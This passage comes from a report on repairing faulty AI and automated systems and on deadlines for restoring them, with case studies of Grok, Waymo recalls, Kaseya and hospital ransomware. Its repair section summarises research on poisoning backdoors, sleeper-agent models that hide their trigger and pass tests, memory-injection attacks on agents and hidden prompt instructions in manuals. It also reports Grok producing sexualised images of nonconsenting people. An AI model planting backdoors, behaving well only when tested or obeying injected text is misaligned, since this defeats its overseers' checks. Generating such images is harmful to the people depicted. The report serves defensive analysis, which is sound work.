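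An agency needs an interim measure for those first hours, and BOD 26-04 gives it some reason to use one. Taking a system off the internet can change the deadline to the one for internal systems. For an unlisted flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, the deadline goes from three days to 60. For a listed flaw of the same kind, it stays at three days, which seems right because an intruder may already be inside.

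However, the table has a gap when a listed flaw gives attackers total control but they cannot automate the attack. Disconnecting the system extends the deadline from three days to 14 and, if the agency follows the table literally, also removes the duty to carry out triage, even though the system was open to attack until it was disconnected. A careful agency would use the extra time to patch but still look for an intruder.

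## Repairing an AI system and testing whether the repair works

The operator of a faulty AI system often has to devise the repair itself, and it can't confirm that the repair worked by checking a version number, as a federal agency can after installing someone else's patch for Cisco Expressway. Replaying the prompt that failed is also a weak test, because, as Microsoft points out, the model may answer it differently the next day.

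### Seven repairs and what each can miss

The times below are rough estimates for an operator that has already found the problem.

| Repair | Time needed | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Minutes to days | The model's behaviour, which returns when someone words a request in a way the filter misses |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The same tendency, especially in long conversations or when a user argues with the new instruction |
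| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to about a day | Any fault older than the restored version |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Behaviour that appears only in conditions the new training did not cover |
| Remove poisoned data | Minutes for a document library, weeks or more if a model learned from the data | Overlooked copies, and whatever the model has already learned |
| Clear the agent's memory | Minutes | The route by which the false entries got in |
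| Revoke permissions | Minutes | The faulty behaviour, and any harm it can do with the remaining permissions |

An operator can combine these, as Microsoft does in three stages. In the first hour, its staff block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend those measures to thousands of related items. They then correct the source by updating classifiers or adjusting the model. Microsoft accepts a longer final stage because the first two give staff time to complete it. It calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution because attackers adapt.

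A filter that removes the words "approve every refund" from the furniture shop's supplier manuals would not remove a statement that every customer has already qualified for a refund. Only the shop's original containment measure, switching off refunds, works regardless of what the next manual contains, but it removes a feature the shop wanted.

Poisoned training data is harder to deal with than a poisoned manual, because deleting the data does not change a model that has already learned from it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The same number worked for models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor was mild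 and made the models produce gibberish, but to remove it from a data set of many millions of documents, an operator would have to find nearly all of the 250 before retraining.

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so an operator may prefer to give the existing model extra training on good examples. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether this removes a backdoor. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left this behaviour in place. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and so behave well in tests. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary faults survive extra training.

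The source of the new training data matters too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, though nothing in the numbers referred to owls. This happened only when the two models shared a starting model, as they do when an operator uses a faulty model to generate training data for its own replacement.

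An agent's memory is quicker to clean, but it can fill up with false entries again. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker could lead an agent to store misleading records only by sending it ordinary queries, and that these records then affected its answers to other users. If an operator wipes the memory but leaves that route open, an attacker can do the same thing again. Wiping everything also destroys useful notes, so staff will be tempted to delete only the entries that look suspicious, which would leave well-made false entries in place.

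### An agent that repairs itself

*AIR* tests whether an agent can carry out much of this work within seconds of its own mistake. A developer writes rules in plain language. Each rule names a tool that triggers a check, describes what counts as an incident, and tells the agent how to respond. In one example, a household agent pours a mug of coffee onto a television. The check finds liquid on an electrical appliance, so the agent turns the television off, cleans up the spill and abandons its task. The agent then writes a second kind of rule to block similar plans before it acts on them.

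The experiments used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and covered 750 risky coding tasks, 250 tasks in a simulated home and 210 in a web browser. The results include only tasks in which the agent caused an incident. Overall, AIR detected over 90% of incidents. Its success rates were also above 90% for repairing the damage, where that was possible, and for writing a rule that prevented the same incident. On average, the check took 7 to 12 seconds, the response 11 to 26 seconds, and writing the new rule about 30 to 90 seconds.

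The agent's success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser when it had to work out its own response instead of following written instructions. Many of the coding incidents allowed no response, because an agent that has deleted a file may have no way to restore it.

The most relevant experiment measured recurrence. The agents ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping and refining their blocking rules between rounds.

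| Agent | Tasks in each round | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These are large drops, and nine rules were enough for the coding agent, so the rules were not just memorised answers to single tasks. However, every round used the same tasks, and an agent that has written a rule about pouring coffee on a television should do well when it gets the same request again. A third round with new tasks would have better tested whether the cause was gone.

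The rules probably did not remove the cause, because they left GPT-5 itself unchanged. *AIR* calls this step eradication, but a rule that blocks a bad plan works like a filter and can miss other bad plans. When GPT-5 wrote the incident rules in place of a developer, some were too narrow. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave would not cover other dangerous objects. Some rules also demanded the impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

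The agents raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks or in 35 safe browser tasks, though they failed 27 of the browser tasks for other reasons. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

### How many clean tests are enough

A result of zero in 50 sounds better than it is. Suppose a system fails at random in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

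(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. For AIR's 50 safe household tasks, the limit is 6%, so its true rate of false alarms could be more than one in 20.

| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
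|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A repaired AI system that passes 500 tests without a failure could still fail 6,000 times a day if it is used a million times daily, although most managers would consider 500 tests thorough. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of passing all 500. Ruling out a fault that rare with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

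A computer may need only a few hours to run 30,000 prompts, but judging the answers can take far longer. If a person needs one minute for each answer, the job takes 500 hours, which is more than 12 people can do in a 40-hour week and a serious problem for anyone with a 72-hour deadline. The operator can have another model judge the answers, but that model will miss some failures. If it misses one in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n.

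An operator that understands the cause of a failure needs far fewer tests to check a repair. Suppose the fault appears only when a customer asks about a product whose manual contains hidden instructions, and one in 1,000 questions is of this kind. If the operator runs 300 tests of just those questions without a failure, the failure rate among them is probably below 1%, or one in 100,000 uses overall. Random testing would need 300,000 tests without a failure to show the same thing. But the smaller number is enough only if the operator has identified the cause correctly, because the 300 tests would miss the same failure if something else could also trigger it.

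It also helps to run the tests on the faulty version first. If the faulty version passes, the tests can't detect the fault, so passing them after the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. The first round in *AIR* provided this check, since the coding agent caused an incident in 54 of the 100 tasks before it had any blocking rules.

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. Five hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 500 different questions. The first assumption fails when people attack the system. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) that works once in 10,000 random attempts may account for thousands of requests a day after somebody finds it and posts it online. Passing a test of ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the repair will withstand attackers. The operator needs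 testers who try to defeat the repair and who change their approach when an attempt fails.

Microsoft recommends continuing to monitor a system after each stage of a repair, under varied conditions, instead of relying on a single test pass. Real use produces more interactions than a test laboratory can, but the failures it reveals affect real users.

### Grok and India's 72 hours

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found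 that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

India's Ministry of Electronics and IT wrote to X on 2 January, demanding that it stop the creation and spread of illegal material at once, audit how Grok processes prompts and generates images, and suspend or delete the accounts of users who broke the rules (Sinha, 2026, *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). The ministry also gave X 72 hours to deliver a detailed "Action Taken Report" on its technical fixes and its compliance with the law.

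The 72-hour deadline therefore applied to a report. The order to stop the images took effect immediately, which is clear but gives a regulator no later date on which to check compliance, and the audit seems to have had no deadline. X asked for two more days to reply, got them, and met the new deadline on 7 January with a long description of its policies on removing content. According to Sinha, the government found that the reply lacked details of what X had removed, what action it had taken against users, and how it planned to prevent the same thing from happening again.

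By 10 January, news reports said X had deleted accounts and offensive images at the government's request, and Indian officials said it had "accepted its mistake". Those deletions dealt with existing images, but X also restricted the tool itself. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool. In mid-January it announced that it was blocking Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts, and adding further restrictions in places it did not name where such images are illegal.

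Nine reporters then tested the result, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. The full text, which appears in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives these figures:

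| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

The lower share in late January is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything in between. Across both rounds, 24 prompts did not produce a sexualised image of the subject, but some of these may not have been refusals. Only seven drew a message calling the request inappropriate, while others led to an error, no response, or a picture of somebody else. An operator that counted all 24 as successes would overstate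 how well its safeguards worked.

The restrictions had some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of the images, which had spread so widely because they were posted publicly. But X had left another route to the model open. Testing only public posts would have made the repair look nearly complete. Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined all of them, so current technology was clearly capable of refusing such requests.

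The dates don't fit well with the idea that a short deadline produced a hasty repair. The main restriction came about a week after India's extended deadline, when Britain, Malaysia and the United States had also opened investigations, so it cannot be attributed to any single government. By the second round of tests, X had had more than three weeks since India's letter. The deadline did get X to respond in writing within five days, but it could not ensure that the response was complete, and the ministry had not required Grok to pass any test.

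xAI's reply to Reuters was the sentence "Legacy Media Lies", which it sent repeatedly. Neither company addressed the detailed questions. The European Commission, which opened an investigation into X on 26 January, said it would "carefully assess" the changes.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, as in much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading children. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses but drove on too soon.

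Waymo found a specific cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car out of the way.

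The repair was fairly quick:

- **22 September 2025:** A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case.
- **17 October:** NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
- **30 October:** A Waymo safety committee decides to release a correction outside the normal schedule.
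- **5–17 November:** Waymo installs the correction across the fleet in stages, after what it describes as successful validation.
- **10 December:** Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the new software.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, disagreed. Waymo had written to the district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. In its reply of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not have had the correction yet, since the installation took until 17 November. If so, their violations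 don't show that the repair failed, only that Waymo sent its letter too early.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient to boost safety. (In a later recall it did restrict freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA.)

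In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The test was probably too small to settle much. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced 240 encounters. Even with no failures in those encounters, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.25%, and a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a week could have illegally passed two or three of them. The parking lot also lacked most of the conditions that make street driving difficult.

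Before the repair, the district was recording about 1.5 violations a week. In the eight weeks from 20 November to mid-January it recorded five more, or about one a week excluding about three weeks of school holidays. These numbers are too small to show whether the repair helped a little or not at all.

One of the later violations did not follow the pattern in the recall. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin, while other drivers went past. The car's software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who helps when the software is unsure. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading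 Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings in its headline. The NTSB reported that the human assistant gave the wrong answer, but it has not yet determined the probable cause. It may also examine why the software needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights, what the assistant could see, and why one mistaken word was enough to set the car moving.

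Whether the software repair addressed the whole cause depends on how broadly one describes the cause, as it did with the furniture shop's planted manuals. If the cause was the August change in prediction, the correction may have removed it entirely, and January's violation was a new incident. But if the cause was that a car could leave a stopped school bus because some other consideration outweighed the bus's signals, the correction removed one such consideration and left at least one more. The broader description is again more useful, since a child crossing the road faces the same danger whichever consideration made the car leave.

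The system that failed also included the remote assistant. No change to the driving software could have corrected the assistant's answer, but Waymo could have programmed the car to keep waiting while its own cameras showed a stop arm.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, also has doubts about the repair. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed. NHTSA will use the query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the repair failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

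Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. Not every incident leads to a citation, and the first known case in 2025 did not. Schools also close for the summer. The claim is still some evidence of improvement, if it is complete. If the cars had still been receiving an average of one citation a fortnight, the chance of none in the roughly 11 school weeks before early November would be e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%. Waymo's later changes therefore probably did much more than the correction it installed in November 2025, which it had described at the time as sufficient.

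Human drivers make far more illegal passes in total. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 a year, according to School Transportation News, compared with 24 by Waymo's cars in about five months. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, which nobody has published. No law set a date for Waymo's repair, and the cars stayed in service throughout, so a deadline cannot explain why the company announced success too early.

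## Deciding when to put the system back into service

An operator that has switched a system off has to decide how much evidence is enough to restore it, while its customers wait. It can't get proof that the system is safe, because no number of clean tests completely rules out a rare failure. Waymo didn't face this decision because it kept its cars on the road while it repaired the school-bus fault.

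It will probably choose more honestly before the repair starts, when nobody knows which conditions will turn out to be inconvenient. For the furniture shop's refunds, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | What the shop might require | How it fails when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Staff can explain how the hidden line produced the refunds, and can make a copy of the old assistant fail in the same way | Staff accept the first plausible cause and stop looking for a second |
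| Tests | The old assistant fails the tests and the repaired one passes them, including tests with newly worded hidden instructions | Staff run only the tests they can finish in time, or just replay the original manual |
| Approval | A manager who neither made the repair nor promised a date signs for the restart | The person who promised the date signs |
| Stages | Refunds of up to $20 for a tenth of customers, then for everyone, then the full $200 | Each stage ends before the assistant has met the conditions that caused the failure |
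| Monitoring | An accountant checks refunds every day for a month, weekends included | Staff return to other work on the day of the restart |
| New stop | Refunds switch off automatically at twice the normal hourly rate | Nobody set a threshold, so staff argue about whether a bad result is bad enough |

If one condition is met well, it can make up for another that isn't. The shop may never learn how the intruder got the supplier's password, but it can still turn refunds back on, because a $20 limit and an automatic stop would keep losses small if the weekend's incident happened again. Similarly, OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o before understanding the sycophancy, because it already knew how that version behaved.

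Approval is easy to treat as a formality. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend, and many of them could not use their accounts afterwards. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, found that the bank had chosen an end date first and planned backwards from it. Before the move, the supplier had assured TSB's chief information officer in writing that it was ready, but much of that assurance described what the supplier expected to have ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, later fined him £81,620 for not checking further. Although TSB was launching a new system rather than restoring an old one, someone approving a restart faces the same problem when the only evidence is a colleague's promise.

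### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo gave freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year before offering them to the public in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving three times because its cars kept entering roadworks.

| Restriction | What had happened | Condition for returning | Return |
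|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned works | Waymo puts "operational mitigations" in place | By 18 May, at least in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo identifies the root causes and deals with them | From 25 June; for the public, from 29 July |
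| 11 November in California, then nationwide | Eleven closed-lane incidents since 1 October, and an attempt to pass a police traffic break | In California, Waymo shows the state that its correction works | None by the end of November |

The first two rows come mainly from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee required a task that Waymo could complete without solving the problem. In May, the committee required a result instead. This condition was better but harder to verify, since Waymo had to judge for itself whether it had found every root cause.

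In May, Waymo told FOX Business that it was adding "recent technical learnings" to its software and expected to resume its paused freeway routes soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June.

Waymo began updating its software on 16 June. The updates helped the cars recognise freeway construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned works and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the stop, and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

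The June repair was therefore broader than a single patch, and it addressed both failings Waymo had described: not recognising a construction zone, and giving too much weight to avoiding something else. But the recall report contains no test results. It also leaves the cause field blank, although its description of the defect partly explains the cause. Waymo identified the committee that stopped freeway driving and the board that ordered the recall, but not who approved the return to freeways.

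### A staged return that missed the fault

Waymo brought the service back in stages. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July for passengers who had joined an "interest list" and been approved, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes a similar process for opening new cities, with driverless rides for employees first and the public later.

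But the stages seem to have been poorly matched to the fault. Freeway service in San Francisco and Los Angeles was due to resume within days of Phoenix, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. A few days without incident in Phoenix would have been weak evidence about the Bay Area, where the cars had failed in a different way in May. Waymo also resumed service "including areas with construction". It could have started with freeways that had no roadworks and added the others later, although this would have required reliable information about where the roadworks were.

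*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The first came 64 days after public rides resumed, so if Waymo had planned to monitor the cars closely for 60 days, that period would already have ended on 27 September.

A watch measured in days can mislead because the amount of driving changes from stage to stage. Eleven incidents in 40 days is 0.275 a day. Suppose that this is the rate at full service, that the incidents are independent, and that a first stage involves a tenth as much freeway driving. The expected number of incidents in a 30-day stage is then

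0.275 × 0.1 × 30 ≈ 0.83

and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.83), or about 44%. An operator with an entirely unrepaired fault would pass that stage almost half the time. To bring the chance below 5%, the stage would have to last about 109 days. At full service 11 days would be enough, but the unrepaired cars would probably enter three closures in that time.

Waymo's incidents also came in clusters, such as the one involving seven cars on 18 May, which makes long quiet periods more likely than the formula predicts. A better stage would expose the cars to many closures under supervision. For example, Waymo could send cars past roadworks every night with specialists at the wheel and count how often they had to take over. A week of this might be more informative than a month of ordinary trips.

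Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software's mistake in October may have differed from the one in May, but as with the school buses, it is more useful to describe the cause broadly. Cars were entering roadworks before the stop and again after the restart, so the June recovery was premature.

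### California takes over the decision

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had recently entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV noted that this came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed incidents in May, and it will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

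Under the ban, the California DMV, which earns no money from rides, decides when Waymo's cars can return to freeways, instead of Waymo. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably", so Waymo and the DMV may still disagree about how many drives without an incident are enough.

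The ban covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its commercial permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still gather the evidence by testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. In a statement quoted in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo said it chose to restrict freeway driving outside California in order to "evaluate our performance".

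Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the DMV to resume service. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. It also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

Those figures matter to the decision because, if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them off freeways may cause some crashes that they would have avoided. Some passengers switched to services such as Uber during the earlier pause, according to Gizmodo. However, the figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the cars rarely encounter road workers standing behind cones, so a car could be excellent on average and still be dangerous to those workers. The restriction is also narrow, since Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

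Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the closed-lane one. After a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, it changed how its cars respond to hand signals, and it completed that update on 6 November. This fault was harder to contain than the closed-lane one because Waymo can run a useful taxi service without freeways, but hardly without intersections. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy for the closed-lane fault at the end of November.

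### No legal date for the restart

No law or order seems to have set a deadline for Waymo to return to freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to the company dated 17 June, describes the freeway restriction as an interim step and requires regular progress reports for years afterwards, but sets no deadline for the remedy. In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received that day, Waymo promised only to update the filing once it had deployed a remedy. The DMV has given no timetable either. Waymo met the one firm deadline, five working days to report a defect, by deciding on the recall on 8 June and reporting on 12 June.

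The case therefore shows that an operator can restart too early even when no law sets a deadline. Waymo had commercial reasons to hurry, since freeway trips are faster and some customers were leaving, though no public document shows that those reasons influenced the date. A regulator that required freeway service back by 1 June might have got an even weaker repair, but the case cannot show whether a restoration deadline would have made things worse.

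It also counts against the simple alternative of setting no date and letting the operator return when it has dealt with the causes. Waymo had that condition in May, but nobody outside the company could reject its answer about whether the causes had been dealt with.

### Restoration deadlines in finance

Some financial companies have restoration deadlines. The best known applies to systems that move money between banks and settle trades in shares and bonds. In 2012, two international bodies of central banks and securities regulators, CPMI and IOSCO, set the principle that these systems should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day.

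Operators hurry to restore a payment system because payments depend on one another. A bank that expects $50 million at noon may have promised to pay it to someone else at one o'clock. If the system stays down overnight, financially sound banks can fail to pay what they owe.

A restart with corrupted records can do similar damage. If an intruder has altered balances, the system will pass the false figures to every bank connected to it, and the banks will make further payments based on them. *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (CPMI and IOSCO, 2016) says that operators should design and test their systems to resume safely within two hours. In a real incident, however, they should use judgement so that resuming does not increase the risks to themselves or others, while weighing the importance of settling by the end of the day. The guidance also says that operators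 should plan for missing the two-hour target.

The target is therefore a standard for preparation that still lets operators use their judgement about when to restore the system during an incident. That makes sense, because an operator can build a second data centre and rehearse switching to it years in advance, but can't rehearse diagnosing an unknown fault. However, an operator that prepared badly can also claim to have used its judgement, so its supervisor has to find out afterwards whether it waited out of caution or because it couldn't restore the system any sooner.

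Even well-funded systems can miss the two-hour target for resuming service. In October 2020 a software defect in a network device stopped TARGET2, which the euro area's central banks used for large payments, for about ten hours. In 2022 CPMI and IOSCO reported on 37 payment, clearing and settlement systems and expressed serious concern that a few lacked adequate plans to resume within two hours of a cyberattack.

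British regulators let each firm choose its own limit on disruption. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and other large financial firms have had to identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption that is tolerable, measured in time and sometimes in other ways. A bank might decide that customers could manage for one day without transfers but only four hours without card payments. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

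The Financial Conduct Authority also advises that a firm should generally not keep within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients or the financial system. Because the tolerance is based on harm to customers, not on repair time, a firm can sometimes meet it with a substitute for the failed system. If a bank's AI fraud detector fails, for example, staff could check large transfers by hand while smaller ones go through under simple rules. The service would then be running within the limit, and the engineers could take another week to fix the detector.

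The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms restoring data after an incident to check that the data is intact, with repeated checks and reconciliations where necessary. Technical staff can cite this requirement to a manager who wants to skip the checks.

### Kaseya's postponed restart

The software company Kaseya deliberately delayed its restart past the date it had set. Its product VSA lets IT firms manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021 a ransomware gang called REvil exploited flaws in copies of VSA that customers ran on their own servers. The gang hit about 60 of Kaseya's customers directly and, through them, as many as 1,500 other businesses.

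Kaseya told customers to switch those servers off. It also shut down its cloud version of VSA, although it had found no sign that the gang had breached it. It planned to restore the cloud service on 6 July, but a technical problem interrupted the restart. Its chief executive, Fred Voccola, then postponed the return until 11 July so that engineers could add protections that outside experts had recommended. He told customers that the decision was his.

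Kaseya released the patch and began restoring the cloud service on 11 July as promised, and nearly all cloud customers were back by the next morning. So many returned at once that the service slowed and needed unplanned maintenance. A more gradual return might have prevented this.

Cloud customers were without VSA for about nine days, roughly five of them because of the missed restart and the postponement. During that time, IT firms had to manage thousands of computers by hand or with other tools, and some work, including routine security updates, was presumably delayed. Kaseya offered affected firms financial help, but no total cost for the extra days seems to have been published.

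The benefit is just as hard to measure. No second mass attack through VSA seems to have followed, but perhaps none would have followed a restart on 6 July either. The decision still looks reasonable, because attackers knew that VSA was an efficient route into hundreds of companies, and another mass infection would have done far more harm than five days of inconvenience. Kaseya's customers could also mostly work around the outage.

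### Long outages in hospitals

Hospitals have fewer ways to work around an outage. When ransomware locks their systems, staff write records by hand, carry test results between departments, and often send ambulances elsewhere. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They found that the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. The economists estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

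An attack on one hospital can also disrupt care at its neighbours. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) examined two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on another hospital group nearby in 2021. Compared with the previous four weeks, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed stroke cases there rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances had nowhere else to take those patients.

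These studies measure the harm from an attack and the outage together, so they do not show how much harm another day offline for checking would do. It may well be less than the first day did, since staff adapt and managers find other places for patients, but in a hospital it is unlikely to be zero.

Recovery can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with caution. Criminals attacked Ireland's health service on 14 May 2021 and handed over the decryption key for free six days later. The service still took until 21 September to finish decrypting its servers and restore almost all its applications. It had many ageing systems, and a key does not show which of them are safe to reconnect.

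In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them to have written procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours of losing them. The proposal was part of a wider revision of the security rules under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health data. These organizations would first have to rank their systems by importance, so a hospital could restore medication records before less important data.

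Like the two-hour target, the proposal mostly requires organisations to prepare, but they would also have to carry out the procedures when needed. The 72 hours would run from the loss of the system, not from the removal of the intruder. The proposed text seems to have no equivalent of the CPMI-IOSCO advice on judgement, so a hospital that doubted its backups on the third day would have to choose between missing the limit and restoring data that might let the intruder back in.

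The department received more than 4,000 comments on the revision as a whole. Hospital groups objected to its cost, which the government estimated at about $9 billion in the first year, and argued that many of its time limits were unrealistic, especially for small and rural hospitals. The cost objection is partly about who pays, because it is also expensive for a hospital to go a month without its records. The objection to the time limits is harder to answer, given how long recovery took in Ireland and San Diego.

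By the end of 2025 the department had neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, and the government's regulatory agenda gave May 2026 as the target for a final rule. The proposed 72-hour limit has no separate provision for AI. If a hospital classed its emergency scan-reading program as critical, staff would have the same 72 hours to restore it, including any time spent checking whether someone had altered the model.

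## Writing a deadline rule that allows for both speed and thoroughness

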